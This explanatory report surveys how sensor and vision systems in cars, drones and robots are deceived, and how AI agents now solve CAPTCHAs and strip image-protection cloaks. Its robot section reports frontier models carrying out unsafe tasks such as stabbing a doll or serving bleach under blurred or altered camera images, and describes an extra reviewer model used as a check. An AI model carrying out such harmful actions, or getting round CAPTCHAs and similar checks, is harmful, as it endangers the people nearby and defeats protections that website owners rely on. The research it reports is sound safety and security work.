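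Several models can share errors of this kind. Liu and Hu designed an object that misled seven models across three collections of lidar scenes, with access only to each model's final output. Cai and colleagues found a single alteration to lidar data that disrupted several detectors and worked on scenes of different sizes and resolutions. Replacing one detector with another may therefore not remove the weakness. Training on such objects might remove it, because the data still contain the correct shapes.

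A false reflection instead makes the lidar report points where there is no object. A model may detect that these points are false if they form an implausible shape or cast no shadow, meaning that the lidar still detects surfaces behind them. If the points look realistic enough, the model can't tell from the lidar data alone that they are false.

Camera tests also include both kinds of error. In one experiment that Gupta and Passerone describe, reflected sunlight made a classifier read a 30 km/h speed limit as 80 km/h. Other researchers found that shadows could affect sign recognition. Strong glare can also make a sign hard for people to read, and a classifier's error in that case does not count as a perceptual weakness.

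A vehicle's camera can record lighting effects that people nearby cannot see, much as a microphone can record inaudible voice commands. Guo and colleagues used such effects to put stripes into camera images, which made systems misread traffic signs. A better model could learn to recognize a sign through the stripes if enough of it remains visible. Tsuruoka and colleagues caused errors with patches that stand out only in a car's headlights at night.

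Attacks placed on the road surface have also worked. Printed images designed to blend in with the road caused camera-based detectors to report nonexistent objects, including in physical tests. In another experiment, patterns resembling dirt on the road made a lane-keeping system steer left. Drivers would probably ignore both, so these results are closer to adversarial examples than to spoofing.

### From laboratory tests to commercial cars

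Attack success rates in the laboratory may not carry over to cars sold to the public. Several tests in the survey by Gupta and Passerone used YOLOv3, a detector published in 2018, or other research models. One test of camouflage was done with a one-tenth-scale model car and a customised driving simulator. Khan and colleagues list limited real-world testing and a bias towards short-term tests among the main gaps in the research.

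An attack's success rate on single images can differ from its success rate over a whole drive. Suppose an attack makes a detector misread 80% of the images of a sign, and the car acts on a reading only after five identical results in a row. If errors were independent, all five images in a given run would be wrong about 33% of the time. But consecutive images look alike, so one error makes the next more likely, and the true figure would probably lie between 33% and 80%. The attacker would also have several chances as the car approached the sign.

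If a car stores the signs it has passed, a brief attack may have no effect once the car has stored the correct speed limit. But if it stores a false limit, the error can continue after the sign is out of view. An attack's success rate on separate photographs doesn't capture either effect.

The stereo-camera study comes closer to commercial conditions because it tested cameras already on sale and triggered braking in driving software. But a manufacturer may combine the camera with radar, check its readings over time or limit how hard the car can brake. To measure the risk to a particular car, researchers would have to test the complete vehicle with the manufacturer's current software.

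### What happens when two sensors disagree

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Early fusion combines the sensors' raw or lightly processed data. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately, then combines the results, for example by matching a car detected by the camera with one detected by lidar.

A simple form of late fusion weights each reading by its precision, which is one divided by the square of its standard error. Suppose a camera system estimates that an obstacle is 40 metres away, with a standard error of 4 metres, and lidar reports 20 metres, with a standard error of 1 metre. The combined estimate is:

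(40/4² + 20/1²) / (1/4² + 1/1²) = 22.5 / 1.0625 = 21.2 metres

The combined estimate is 21.2 metres whichever sensor is false. If the obstacle is really 20 metres away, that is only 1.2 metres too far. If it is 40 metres away, the estimate is 18.8 metres too close, because the formula gives the false lidar reading 16 times as much weight as the correct camera reading. In that case, the car's estimate would have been much better with the camera alone.

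A consistency check would catch this. The two readings differ by 20 metres, and the standard error of that difference is √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1 metres. The difference is therefore 4.9 standard errors, far more than ordinary measurement error is likely to produce.

The check shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to distrust. A third sensor can help. If radar reports 39 metres with a standard error of 2 metres, it agrees closely with the camera and differs from lidar by 8.5 standard errors. Leaving out lidar gives a combined estimate of 39.2 metres. Averaging all three readings, weighted by precision, still gives 24.6 metres, so adding a correct sensor is of limited use unless the software can also reject a false reading.

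A lower threshold catches smaller differences but raises more false alarms. A limit of three standard errors would flag differences above 12.4 metres and miss smaller ones. If the sensors work correctly and their errors are normally distributed, it would still raise a false alarm on about 0.27% of comparisons. At ten comparisons per second, that is about one every 37 seconds, too many for a car that brakes at each one. The software could wait for repeated disagreements, but it would then respond more slowly to a real fault.

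Software can also check whether sensor readings change plausibly over time. An obstacle whose measured distance drops from 40 to 20 metres in a tenth of a second would have to be approaching at 720 km/h. Software can reject that movement as implausible even if only one sensor detects the obstacle. It may have more trouble with a false reading that changes gradually, because real obstacles also approach gradually.

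### Attacks on two sensors at once

Cross-checking sensors works only if at least one of them gives useful independent evidence. Khan and colleagues found that most studies attack one type of sensor alone and only a few test sensor fusion. Those few show that two sensors can give the same false reading.

Hallyburton and colleagues misled systems that combine cameras and lidar by keeping the false lidar readings consistent with the camera image. This works because a camera shows an object's direction much more precisely than its distance. If the false readings place a real car at the wrong distance but in the same direction, the camera image may not clearly contradict them. They tested the attack on three lidar-only designs and five models that combine lidar with cameras. According to Gupta and Passerone, the combined models merged the sensor data at a range of stages, from early features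 to the tracking of objects over time.

Other experiments used real objects. Cao and colleagues studied physical attacks that target camera and lidar perception together. Zhu and colleagues designed objects that interfered with cameras, lidar and radar simultaneously and bypassed checks that relied on several sensors. Wei and colleagues made patches that worked against both visible-light and infrared pedestrian detectors. Both kinds of image still contained a real person whom a better detector might recognize.

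Khan and colleagues conclude that attackers can exploit the redundancy meant to make cars safer. The experiments support a narrower conclusion, that redundancy can fail if sensors share a blind spot or the software combines their readings badly. They do not show that a car with several sensors is generally easier to mislead than a car with one. Interfering with several sensors consistently is usually harder, and many of the tests involved research models rather than complete commercial cars.

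The number of sensors also matters less than how independent they are. Two identical cameras facing the same repeating pattern may make the same error. Radar distance measurements don't depend on the pattern's appearance, so they are a more useful check. But a different type of sensor may not help if the fusion model relies mostly on the misleading one. The stereo attack also affected a model that combined stereo with lidar.

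### Drones and position errors

Drones often have fewer independent ways to check their surroundings than driverless cars. Khan and colleagues note that many drones rely heavily on satellite navigation and motion sensors, or on optical flow, which estimates movement from changes in a camera image.

Motion sensors can reveal a sudden false change in the position a receiver calculates from satellite signals. If that position jumps by 50 metres in a second while the accelerometers record almost no movement, at least one of them is wrong. But motion sensors are a poor check over longer periods because small errors accumulate. A constant acceleration error of 0.05 metres per second squared produces a position error of 2.5 metres after ten seconds and 90 metres after a minute. By then, a drone could no longer use its motion sensors alone to detect a satellite position error of 50 metres.

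Sound can also disturb a gyroscope, a type of motion sensor. The flight controller then receives a false measurement of rotation and may correct a movement that never happened. A second gyroscope of a different design, or a camera that could show whether the horizon was tilting, would provide new evidence.

Software can improve camera tracking more easily when the image is correct. In the test by Burbano and colleagues, false lettering misled a drone system about which car to follow, even though the camera recorded the car accurately. A better model might compare the car's shape, route and earlier appearance instead of relying on the lettering. The University of Florida warns that the stereo-distance weakness could also affect drones, but its driving test used a car, so the effect on drones is less certain.

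### Robots with blurred or false images

Frontier multimodal models can now control robot arms from camera images, so their visual errors can cause physical harm. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) reports the results of RoboSpoof, in which the research group Robocurve tested whether such models would still recognize unsafe tasks when their view was poor or false.

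The researchers gave five models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon) control of a real robot with two arms and three cameras. After each action, the model received new images and chose what to do next.

The correct response to all five tasks was to refuse. The tasks included stabbing an object that was a baby doll, pouring water into a toaster and preparing a drink from a bottle labelled as bleach. The researchers ran each task with clear images, with every image blurred, and with images altered to make the task look harmless. For example, the altered images showed the doll as an apple and the bleach with the label of an ordinary drink.

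The models attempted the unsafe task in 81 of 300 trials with clear images (27%), 263 of 300 with blurred images (88%) and 291 of 300 with altered images (97%).

| | Attempts with blurred images | Attempts with altered images |
|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks | 88% | 97% |
| Stabbing task | 85% | 100% |
| Drink task | 97% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, all tasks | 45% | 85% |
| Other four models, all tasks | 97–100% | about 100% |

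Gemini showed nearly all the remaining caution. Assuming each model had 60 trials per condition, Gemini accounted for 33 of the 37 trials without an attempt under blur and all nine such trials with altered images. The difference between models under blur is far too large to be due to chance.

The two kinds of interference test different abilities. A person who saw only the altered images would also see an apple instead of a doll, so a model that proceeds may have read the altered images correctly. Gemini may have refused some of these tasks because it noticed signs of alteration, or because it was generally more cautious.

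A model given blurred images could recognize that it lacked information and stop, move a camera closer or ask the user what the object was. Four of the five models almost always continued instead. Gemini's result suggests that a model can behave more safely without a better camera. A fair measure would also compare how often each model refuses harmless tasks under the same blur, because a robot that stopped whenever its view was slightly unclear would be safe in this test but of little use in a kitchen.

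The results measure dangerous decisions, not injuries, because the containers were empty and the electrical socket was not live. A separate AI model judged whether the robot had attempted each task, and the researchers did not check the final positions of the objects. They also blurred every frame from all three cameras, so one dirty lens might have much less effect if the other two stayed clear.

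### Robots that fail without an attacker

Robots can make unsafe decisions even with a clear view. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that models explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials of hazardous tasks in RoboHarm, Robocurve's earlier test. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task. In RoboSpoof, the models made no attempt in 219 of 300 trials with clear images. The two tests used different sets of models and counted different outcomes, so this gap does not show how much models improved.

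Robots can also misunderstand ordinary surroundings. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, tested five Claude models in six everyday situations. Given text descriptions of the situations, the models nearly always behaved safely. When the same models controlled a simulated robot, they often failed to understand their environment. In one situation, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a knife to a toddler in 30 of 100 simulations.

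The researchers designed these situations to expose failures, so the rates do not predict how often a household robot would cause harm. But they show that a model that has learned a safety rule can still fail to recognize when it applies. More text-based safety training may not correct that error.

*Phantom Menace* (2025) tested vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements, by simulating the effects of physical attacks on cameras and microphones. Vulnerability depended on both the task and the model's design. Adversarial training, which exposes models to disrupted sensor data, made them more robust to these disturbances while preserving their ordinary performance. This is evidence that software can adapt to damaged readings, but not that it can recover information a sensor never recorded.

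Developers can also add checks outside the main model. *LEASH* (Huang, 2026) tested six frontier models on 92 simulated and 13 physical robot tasks and found generally high harm rates. When a separate model reviewed each task, each action and each irreversible step before the robot could proceed, harm fell for all six models, and they largely kept their ability to complete tasks.

Such a reviewer can catch a main model that ignores a visible hazard or acts too quickly. But if both models receive the same altered image, the reviewer will also mistake the object for a harmless apple. To detect the deception reliably, it needs a separate camera or another source of information about the object.

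### What better models can and cannot repair

Whether a more capable model can help depends on how much correct information still reaches it.

| Situation | Correct information available | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| Lidar records a printed object, and the model calls it a vehicle | Yes | Better training |
| A repeating pattern confuses a stereo camera | Some, such as the size of a familiar object | Better matching, or a sensor that measures distance in another way |
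| Blur hides an object's identity | Little or none | A model that stops and asks, or a clearer camera |
| Camera and lidar disagree | Yes, if one is correct | A third sensor, or more precise readings |
| A drone has one false position and no other evidence | No | An independent way to measure position |
| An attacker replaces every camera image | No | A protected camera connection, or another sensor |

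Better models can also make checks between sensors more sensitive. In the fusion example, suppose a new vision model reduces the camera's standard error from 4 metres to 1 metre. With the same threshold of three standard errors, the check would flag differences above 4.2 metres instead of 12.4. The lidar would remain just as easy to spoof, but if the camera estimate were exactly right, the largest lidar error that could pass the check would move the combined estimate by 2.1 metres instead of 11.6.

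This benefit depends on the camera having a useful view. In thick fog, a better vision model could not restore the missing detail, and the car might have to rely on radar.

Software updates can improve the models in vehicles already in use, but adding a sensor may require a new vehicle. An owner may therefore see fewer recognition errors over time while weaknesses caused by missing sensors remain.

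More caution can also help attackers. If a robot stops whenever its sensors disagree, they may be able to stop it without controlling what it perceives. Stopping is usually safe for a robot arm above an empty table, but a car on a busy road or a drone in flight also needs a way to continue safely until it can stop.

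## Evidence from roads and war

Field reports cover complete vehicles running current software in real weather and traffic, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Nobody repeats the same drive with a different model, companies don't identify every failure, and published documents can omit important details. For example, Lambert (2026), in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, describes a fatal crash in which Tesla's data showed that its driver assistance was on, but the public version contains redactions.

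Field reports also mix perception failures with planning failures. A car that drives into floodwater may have missed the water, which is a perceptual error, or it may have detected the water and carried on, which is a planning error.

### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a driver-assistance system that relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, while other developers of self-driving cars use radar or lidar alongside cameras, as Newsday notes.

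The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes, one of them fatal. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, such as glare, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. In each of the further crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's responses, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

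FSD therefore made two perceptual errors in those further crashes: it missed a vehicle, and it either failed to recognise that its view was poor or warned the driver too late. Most models in the RoboSpoof test also continued when their images were blurred. But glare and fog make it harder for people to see too, and NHTSA's summary includes no estimate of what an attentive driver could have seen, so some of these crashes may not involve a perceptual weakness in the strict sense.

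Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. In April 2025, Tesla had also announced that a new way of processing camera signals eliminated the effect of glare, but NHTSA gives no crash data that would test this.

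The count of nine crashes is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify crashes consistently because of limits in its data, and Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* reports that the regulator is examining six more. Even with a complete count, calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far cars had driven on FSD in similar conditions.

In March 2026, NHTSA moved the case to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. It must complete this stage before it can seek a recall. In July, the regulator demanded an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). The title alone doesn't establish that radar would have prevented these crashes. The investigation was still open in August, when NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request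 for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla more time to answer some questions.

In July 2026, NHTSA ended a four-year inquiry into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas, citing the low hazard demonstrated, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). This does not necessarily mean that the fault has gone, because cars could still brake for no good reason without causing many crashes.

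### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. When it recalls them, it usually changes their software or restricts where they can go, and it describes the fault in a report to NHTSA. The table lists the main recalls relevant to perception and planning, with the date of each report.

| Recall | Vehicles | Source of the fault | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility poles, June 2024 | 672 | Perception and map | Waymo updated both |
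| Chains and gates, May 2025 | 1,212 | Detection or response | Waymo reports a much lower collision risk |
| School buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | Planning | Most known violations came after the update |
| Flooded roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Planning | Waymo restricted routes while it developed a final remedy |
| Freeway construction, July 2026 | 3,871 | Recognition, priorities or both | Closed-lane incidents continued after the update |
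| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | Not yet clear | Waymo suspended freeway trips; no final remedy yet |

The utility-pole recall is the clearest example of a perceptual fault. In May 2024, an empty Waymo hit a wooden pole while pulling over in a Phoenix alley. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), the fault arose when the perception system gave a pole a low "damage score" and the map showed no hard road edge in front of it. Waymo updated the software and map on every affected car within 16 days of the crash. *The Waymo Utility Pole Crash* (2024), a post on a safety blog, notes that the recall report does not explain how such a basic error went undetected in reviews, simulation and road testing.

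Waymo does not separate errors in detecting chains and gates from errors in responding to them. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) lists 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo says its November 2024 software "significantly reduced" the likelihood of further collisions, but the report gives no collision rate before or after the update. The last listed collision happened on 11 December, while Waymo was still rolling out the update to its fleet.

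In April 2026, an empty Waymo detected potentially impassable water on a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove into it anyway, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The fault was in planning rather than perception. The recall covered both the fifth and sixth generations of Waymo's driving system, so the newer generation had not removed the fault.

#### A fault that arrived with an update

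US drivers generally have to stay stopped while a school bus flashes its red lights or extends its stop arm. Waymo's school-bus fault began in August 2025, when new software changed how its system predicted the intentions of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a bus then wrongly classified themselves as blocking it or another priority vehicle, and moved off. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 traffic citations and no collisions from this behaviour.

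On 17 November 2025, Waymo finished installing a fix to stop its cars from illegally passing school buses, and said it believed they now did better than human drivers around the buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The violations continued, and by January 2026 the Austin school district had counted 24 (Ekbatani, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, 2026).

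One of these incidents shows how a simple count can mislead, because a human made the decisive mistake. On 12 January, a Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin. Its software could not identify the bus with certainty, so the car sent a query to a remote human assistant about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to the preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the federal body that investigates transport accidents.

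In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the reported incidents came after Waymo installed it, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). Later changes may have worked, but citations include only the violations that someone recorded and penalised.

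#### Construction zones

The freeway cases are the best evidence that a recognition problem can persist after an update, although planning errors also contributed. Six times in April 2026, Waymos in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to the system failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both.

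By 29 June, every driverless Waymo had software meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight. But between 1 October and 9 November, the company recorded 11 more closed-lane incidents (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or injury. California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo also suspended freeway trips elsewhere.

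The 13 spring events occurred within about 40 days, as did the 11 autumn events. Without the freeway mileage for both periods, we cannot tell whether the update lowered the rate, but the problem that remained was serious enough for the regulator to act.

A second recall in November concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand. Waymo had already corrected the software when it filed the recall, according to Rivers.

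None of these Tesla or Waymo documents attributes a failure to someone deliberately deceiving a car's sensors. This is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because investigators usually start from a crash or a traffic violation, and a car that misread an altered sign might leave much the same record as one that misread an ordinary sign. Still, cones, glare and a wooden pole were enough to cause the known failures without an attacker.

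### Satellite navigation in war zones

Deliberate deception is much better documented in satellite navigation. OPSGROUP, an association of flight operations workers, estimated that false satellite signals affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. Many of these flights passed near conflict zones, though their pilots were usually not the intended targets.

Interference has also made precision weapons less effective. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that Excalibur, a satellite-guided artillery shell, had an efficiency rate of about 70% when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later, after Russian forces had adapted their electronic warfare, the rate was 6%. These figures come from testimony, not a controlled trial, so other changes on the battlefield may have contributed to the drop.

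Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Developers have responded with drones that use a camera and onboard software to continue towards a target after losing the link. In *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. This too is a field estimate, and the drones, pilots and targets may have differed between attacks with and without autonomous navigation.

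### From dependence on signals to dependence on sight

A drone that doesn't need a radio link is harder to jam, but its software has to recognise the target or the ground below. Cloud, darkness and camouflage can cause failures that a human pilot with a working video link might have avoided.

Russian crews laid tyres on parked bombers, possibly to exploit this dependence. In 2024, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres on an aircraft's wings could make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise it as an aircraft. Moore presented no test results with this judgement. Observers had also suggested that the tyres were meant to protect the aircraft from drone strikes.

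In June 2025, Ukrainian drones hit bombers at several Russian air bases, and footage showed tyres on some of the bombers. The attack does not show whether tyres confuse image matching, because human pilots guided drones by video. A fair test would compare the same recognition system on aircraft with and without tyres, and no such result is public for the weapons in question.

Evidence from decoys is even harder to interpret. The Washington Post reported in 2022 that wooden replicas of Ukrainian rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles, according to Ukrainian officials. Russian drones had spotted the replicas, but people probably viewed the footage and chose the targets, so the error may have been human.

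Tesla created a similar dependence on cameras when it moved away from radar, though no adversary was involved. Cameras became FSD's only way to detect a vehicle ahead, so glare could hide a vehicle that radar might have detected. Under heavy jamming, a drone's radio link usually fails, so relying on a camera that sometimes fails may still be worthwhile, as Bondar's estimate suggests.

Both sides in Ukraine have also avoided radio jamming without relying on machine vision, by connecting drones to their pilots with fibre-optic cable. A person still interprets the video, but the drone now depends on the cable, so it can fly only as far as the cable allows and is lost if the cable breaks.

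## Protections that rely on machine blind spots

The tyres on Russia's bombers may have been meant to protect them by causing machines to make errors. Websites, artists and people who want to avoid surveillance have tried similar methods, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly.

### CAPTCHAs

A CAPTCHA is a test that a website uses to tell people from programs. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". As Rijo notes in *Explaining CAPTCHA* (2026), the idea was economic. The task should take a person almost no effort but be expensive enough to automate that opening accounts or copying pages in bulk is unprofitable. A CAPTCHA can therefore be useful even if programs sometimes pass it.

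The first CAPTCHAs showed distorted words, which the best models now read almost perfectly. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents that operate a web page as a person would. Four solved every text puzzle, and a fifth solved 97.75%.

Later CAPTCHAs asked visitors to pick out pictures of, for example, traffic lights. After researchers solved Google's version, reCAPTCHA v2, with image classifiers, Google changed the puzzles, which made those solvers largely ineffective. Hossen, Tu and colleagues then built a solver that passed the updated puzzles 83.25% of the time, in about 20 seconds each (*An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2*, 2021). *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2* (2024) reported a success rate of 100%, with a program that needed about as many rounds of pictures as people did.

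That study also found that reCAPTCHA v2 relied heavily on a visitor's cookies and browsing history. Other behavioural checks track how the visitor moves the mouse. These checks don't depend on a perceptual weakness, because a program that reads every picture correctly can still fail them.

### Newer puzzles and newer agents

Designers have also looked for puzzles that are still hard for machines. *Open CaptchaWorld* (2025) tested agents on 20 types of modern CAPTCHA, leaving out distorted text and simple picture sorting as too easy for machines. People passed 93.3% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the best agent, which used OpenAI's o3.

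A pass rate of 40% is already a problem for a website that allows retries. If a program passes with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once in three attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)³

The models in *COGNITION* (2025) passed 42.3% of puzzles on average at the first attempt. At that rate, they would have an 81% chance of passing at least once in three attempts. The study counts a type of puzzle as broken once models pass it more than 40% of the time on average. A website could allow only one attempt, but at the human pass rate in *Open CaptchaWorld*, it would turn away about one person in 15.

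Song and colleagues' results show how much pass rates vary between puzzles and between models.

| Puzzle | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing out text | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moving a slider into place | 98.3% | 92.3% | 68.5% | 48.3% |
| Finding a missing patch | 98.3% | 73.3% | 96.8% | 15.3% |
| Restoring a scrambled picture | 96.5% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 0% |
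| Clicking icons in order | 55.5% | 28.3% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| Average of ten types | 90.0% | 73.8% | 70.0% | 35.4% |

The icon puzzle was the hardest for Opus 4.6, but the model would still have a 91% chance of passing within three attempts if they were independent. The true figure is probably lower, because a model that fails one puzzle is more likely to fail a similar one. These results come from uncluttered pages. Success fell when Song and colleagues added distracting content, and fell further when the agents also had to show a plausible series of actions.

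Opus 4.6 is a general-purpose model, so its average of 90% suggests that general progress alone is enough to solve many puzzles. In *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (2026), training on CAPTCHAs raised the success rate of a weaker open model with 32 billion parameters from 39.3% to 84.2%, well above that of the general-purpose agents in the same test. A puzzle that stops today's general-purpose agents may not stop a model trained to solve it.

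Some simple puzzles still defeat very capable models. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discusses an Anthropic report on a Claude model so powerful that the company restricts access to it. Asked to find the shape that didn't match the others, the model re-examined the same images until the test expired. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an AI solver that rejected a correct answer from a simple script and lost 20 points, while weaker models accepted the answer. But one AI system has completed a 48-stage puzzle based on CAPTCHAs, according to *AI도 '인간 인증' 통과…이제 사람은 어떻게 증명할까* (심, 2026).

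A website can replace a broken CAPTCHA, but the replacement has to be quick and easy for people. The rope-tracing and counting tasks in ActiveVision are candidates because people did far better on them than any model tested, but half a minute per question is a long time to spend logging in. Models did much better when they could write their own image-processing code, though they were then so slow that a time limit would probably stop them for now.

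Cloudflare, which protects websites from unwanted traffic, is working with the makers of Chrome, Firefox and Edge on an alternative to CAPTCHAs, a standard that would let a browser show that a visit is not malicious without giving up the user's privacy, according to Luis A. (2026), in *Cloudflare, Chrome, Firefox y Edge acabarán con los CAPTCHAs*. Unlike a CAPTCHA, such a system would not depend on machines being worse than people at some task. It could also admit an AI agent shopping or booking a hotel for its user, which a CAPTCHA would try to block.

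### What image cloaks promised

An image cloak is a small change that someone makes to a picture before posting it online. The picture looks the same to people, but a model that trains on it learns something false.

Fawkes, released by University of Chicago researchers in 2020, cloaks photographs of faces. Suppose Alice cloaks her photographs and a company collects them to train a face-recognition model. The model learns to associate Alice with features she doesn't have. When a street camera later records her face, the model should identify her as someone else.

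*Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) reported that subtly altering people's photos prevented facial recognition at least 95% of the time, however a company trained its model, and every time against commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. *LowKey* (2021), which presented a rival tool, objected that the commercial test had used a collection of only 50 images.

The head of Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, suggested that the company could use Fawkes to improve its model. Ben Zhao, one of the Fawkes researchers, replied that training on cloaked photographs would corrupt the model, because the company would not know which ones were cloaked. Zhao expected such tools to remain important in the long run, according to the University of Chicago's *UChicago CS Researchers Create New Protection Against Facial Recognition*.

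The same laboratory released Glaze in March 2023 to stop image generators from copying an artist's style. With Glaze's cloak, a realistic charcoal portrait might look like an abstract painting to a model. The researchers were more cautious this time. *Glaze* (2023) acknowledges that future methods might defeat the tool, and Glaze's website calls it "not a permanent solution".

The Nightshade tool was meant to deter companies from using artists' pictures without permission. Image generators train on billions of pictures, but only a small share of them relate to any one prompt. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed in *Nightshade* that a limited number of altered pictures could therefore corrupt a model's response to that prompt. They argued that the tool would be useful even if companies learned to detect the altered pictures, because discarding them would keep the artists' work out of training.

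### How the cloaks failed

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested Fawkes and LowKey on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each of 20 trials, the researchers cloaked all of one celebrity's training photographs and measured how often a model failed to recognise that person in unaltered photographs. An ordinary model failed 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for people whose photographs were not cloaked.

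The researchers then defeated the cloaks in two ways. In the first, targeted attack, they ran the public cloaking tools on photographs of half the celebrities and trained a model to treat the cloaked and original versions as the same person. Its error rate for cloaked users was no higher than for anyone else. Zhao's objection did not apply, because they had made these cloaked photographs themselves and knew which ones they were. They also trained a detector that found 99.8% of cloaked photographs.

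The second way was to use a different face-recognition model, which required no knowledge of the cloaks. The original Fawkes worked only against the model its developers had designed it for and failed even against some older ones. Version 1.0, released in April 2021, worked against several models but not against MagFace, which had appeared a month earlier. LowKey worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP that the researchers had adapted to faces.

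Users of the original Fawkes could not recover their privacy by switching to the new version. The new cloak alone fooled one model every time, but the model's error rate was only 6% when half of a person's photographs had the old cloak and half had the new one. Even one uncloaked photograph greatly weakened the protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used well-prepared photographs and only one cloaked user at a time, which may have made recognition easier than it would be in practice.

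In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools on the work of ten artists. They tried to remove the cloaks with image-processing tools that already existed when the cloaks came out, then trained an image generator on the resulting pictures. People then chose between its imitations and ones made from uncloaked pictures. If they chose its imitations 50% of the time, the cloak had made no difference, while a rate near 0% would mean that it had worked very well.

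The best single method had a median score above 40% against all three tools. Even when the researchers made no attempt to remove the cloak, the score against Glaze was 30%, while its developers' own test implied at most 10%. Small differences in how the two teams trained the generator probably explain the gap, but an artist can't control how a forger trains a model.

When Hönig and colleagues chose the best of four methods of imitating cloaked art for each picture, raters preferred the results to imitations made from uncloaked art. That comparison favours the forger, who had four attempts with cloaked art and only one with uncloaked art. The raters were also online workers, and artists might have noticed more differences in style.

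In reply, Glaze's developers accepted that the best method had a significant effect on version 1 and some effect on version 2.0. They said it also often damaged the picture, especially faces and detailed textures, and released version 2.1 to resist it.

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a program built to recognise and remove cloaks. It detected 99.98% of pictures altered by Nightshade and did not wrongly flag any unaltered ones. If companies discarded the pictures they detected, artists would still get what Nightshade's developers wanted, but a company that can remove the alteration can train on the pictures instead. Foerster told the University of Cambridge that the team hoped to work with others on better protection for artists.

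*Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) reports that ordinary image-editing models can remove cloaks, so a special program may no longer be necessary. Researchers continue to propose stronger cloaks, such as *BlurGuard*, a response to evidence that simple image compression can often undo earlier ones.

### The asymmetry of timing

The artist or user can't change a copy of a cloaked picture after someone has downloaded it. Anyone who wants to train a model on that copy can wait for a better model or a better way to remove the cloak, so the protection lasts only if the cloak withstands every future model and removal method.

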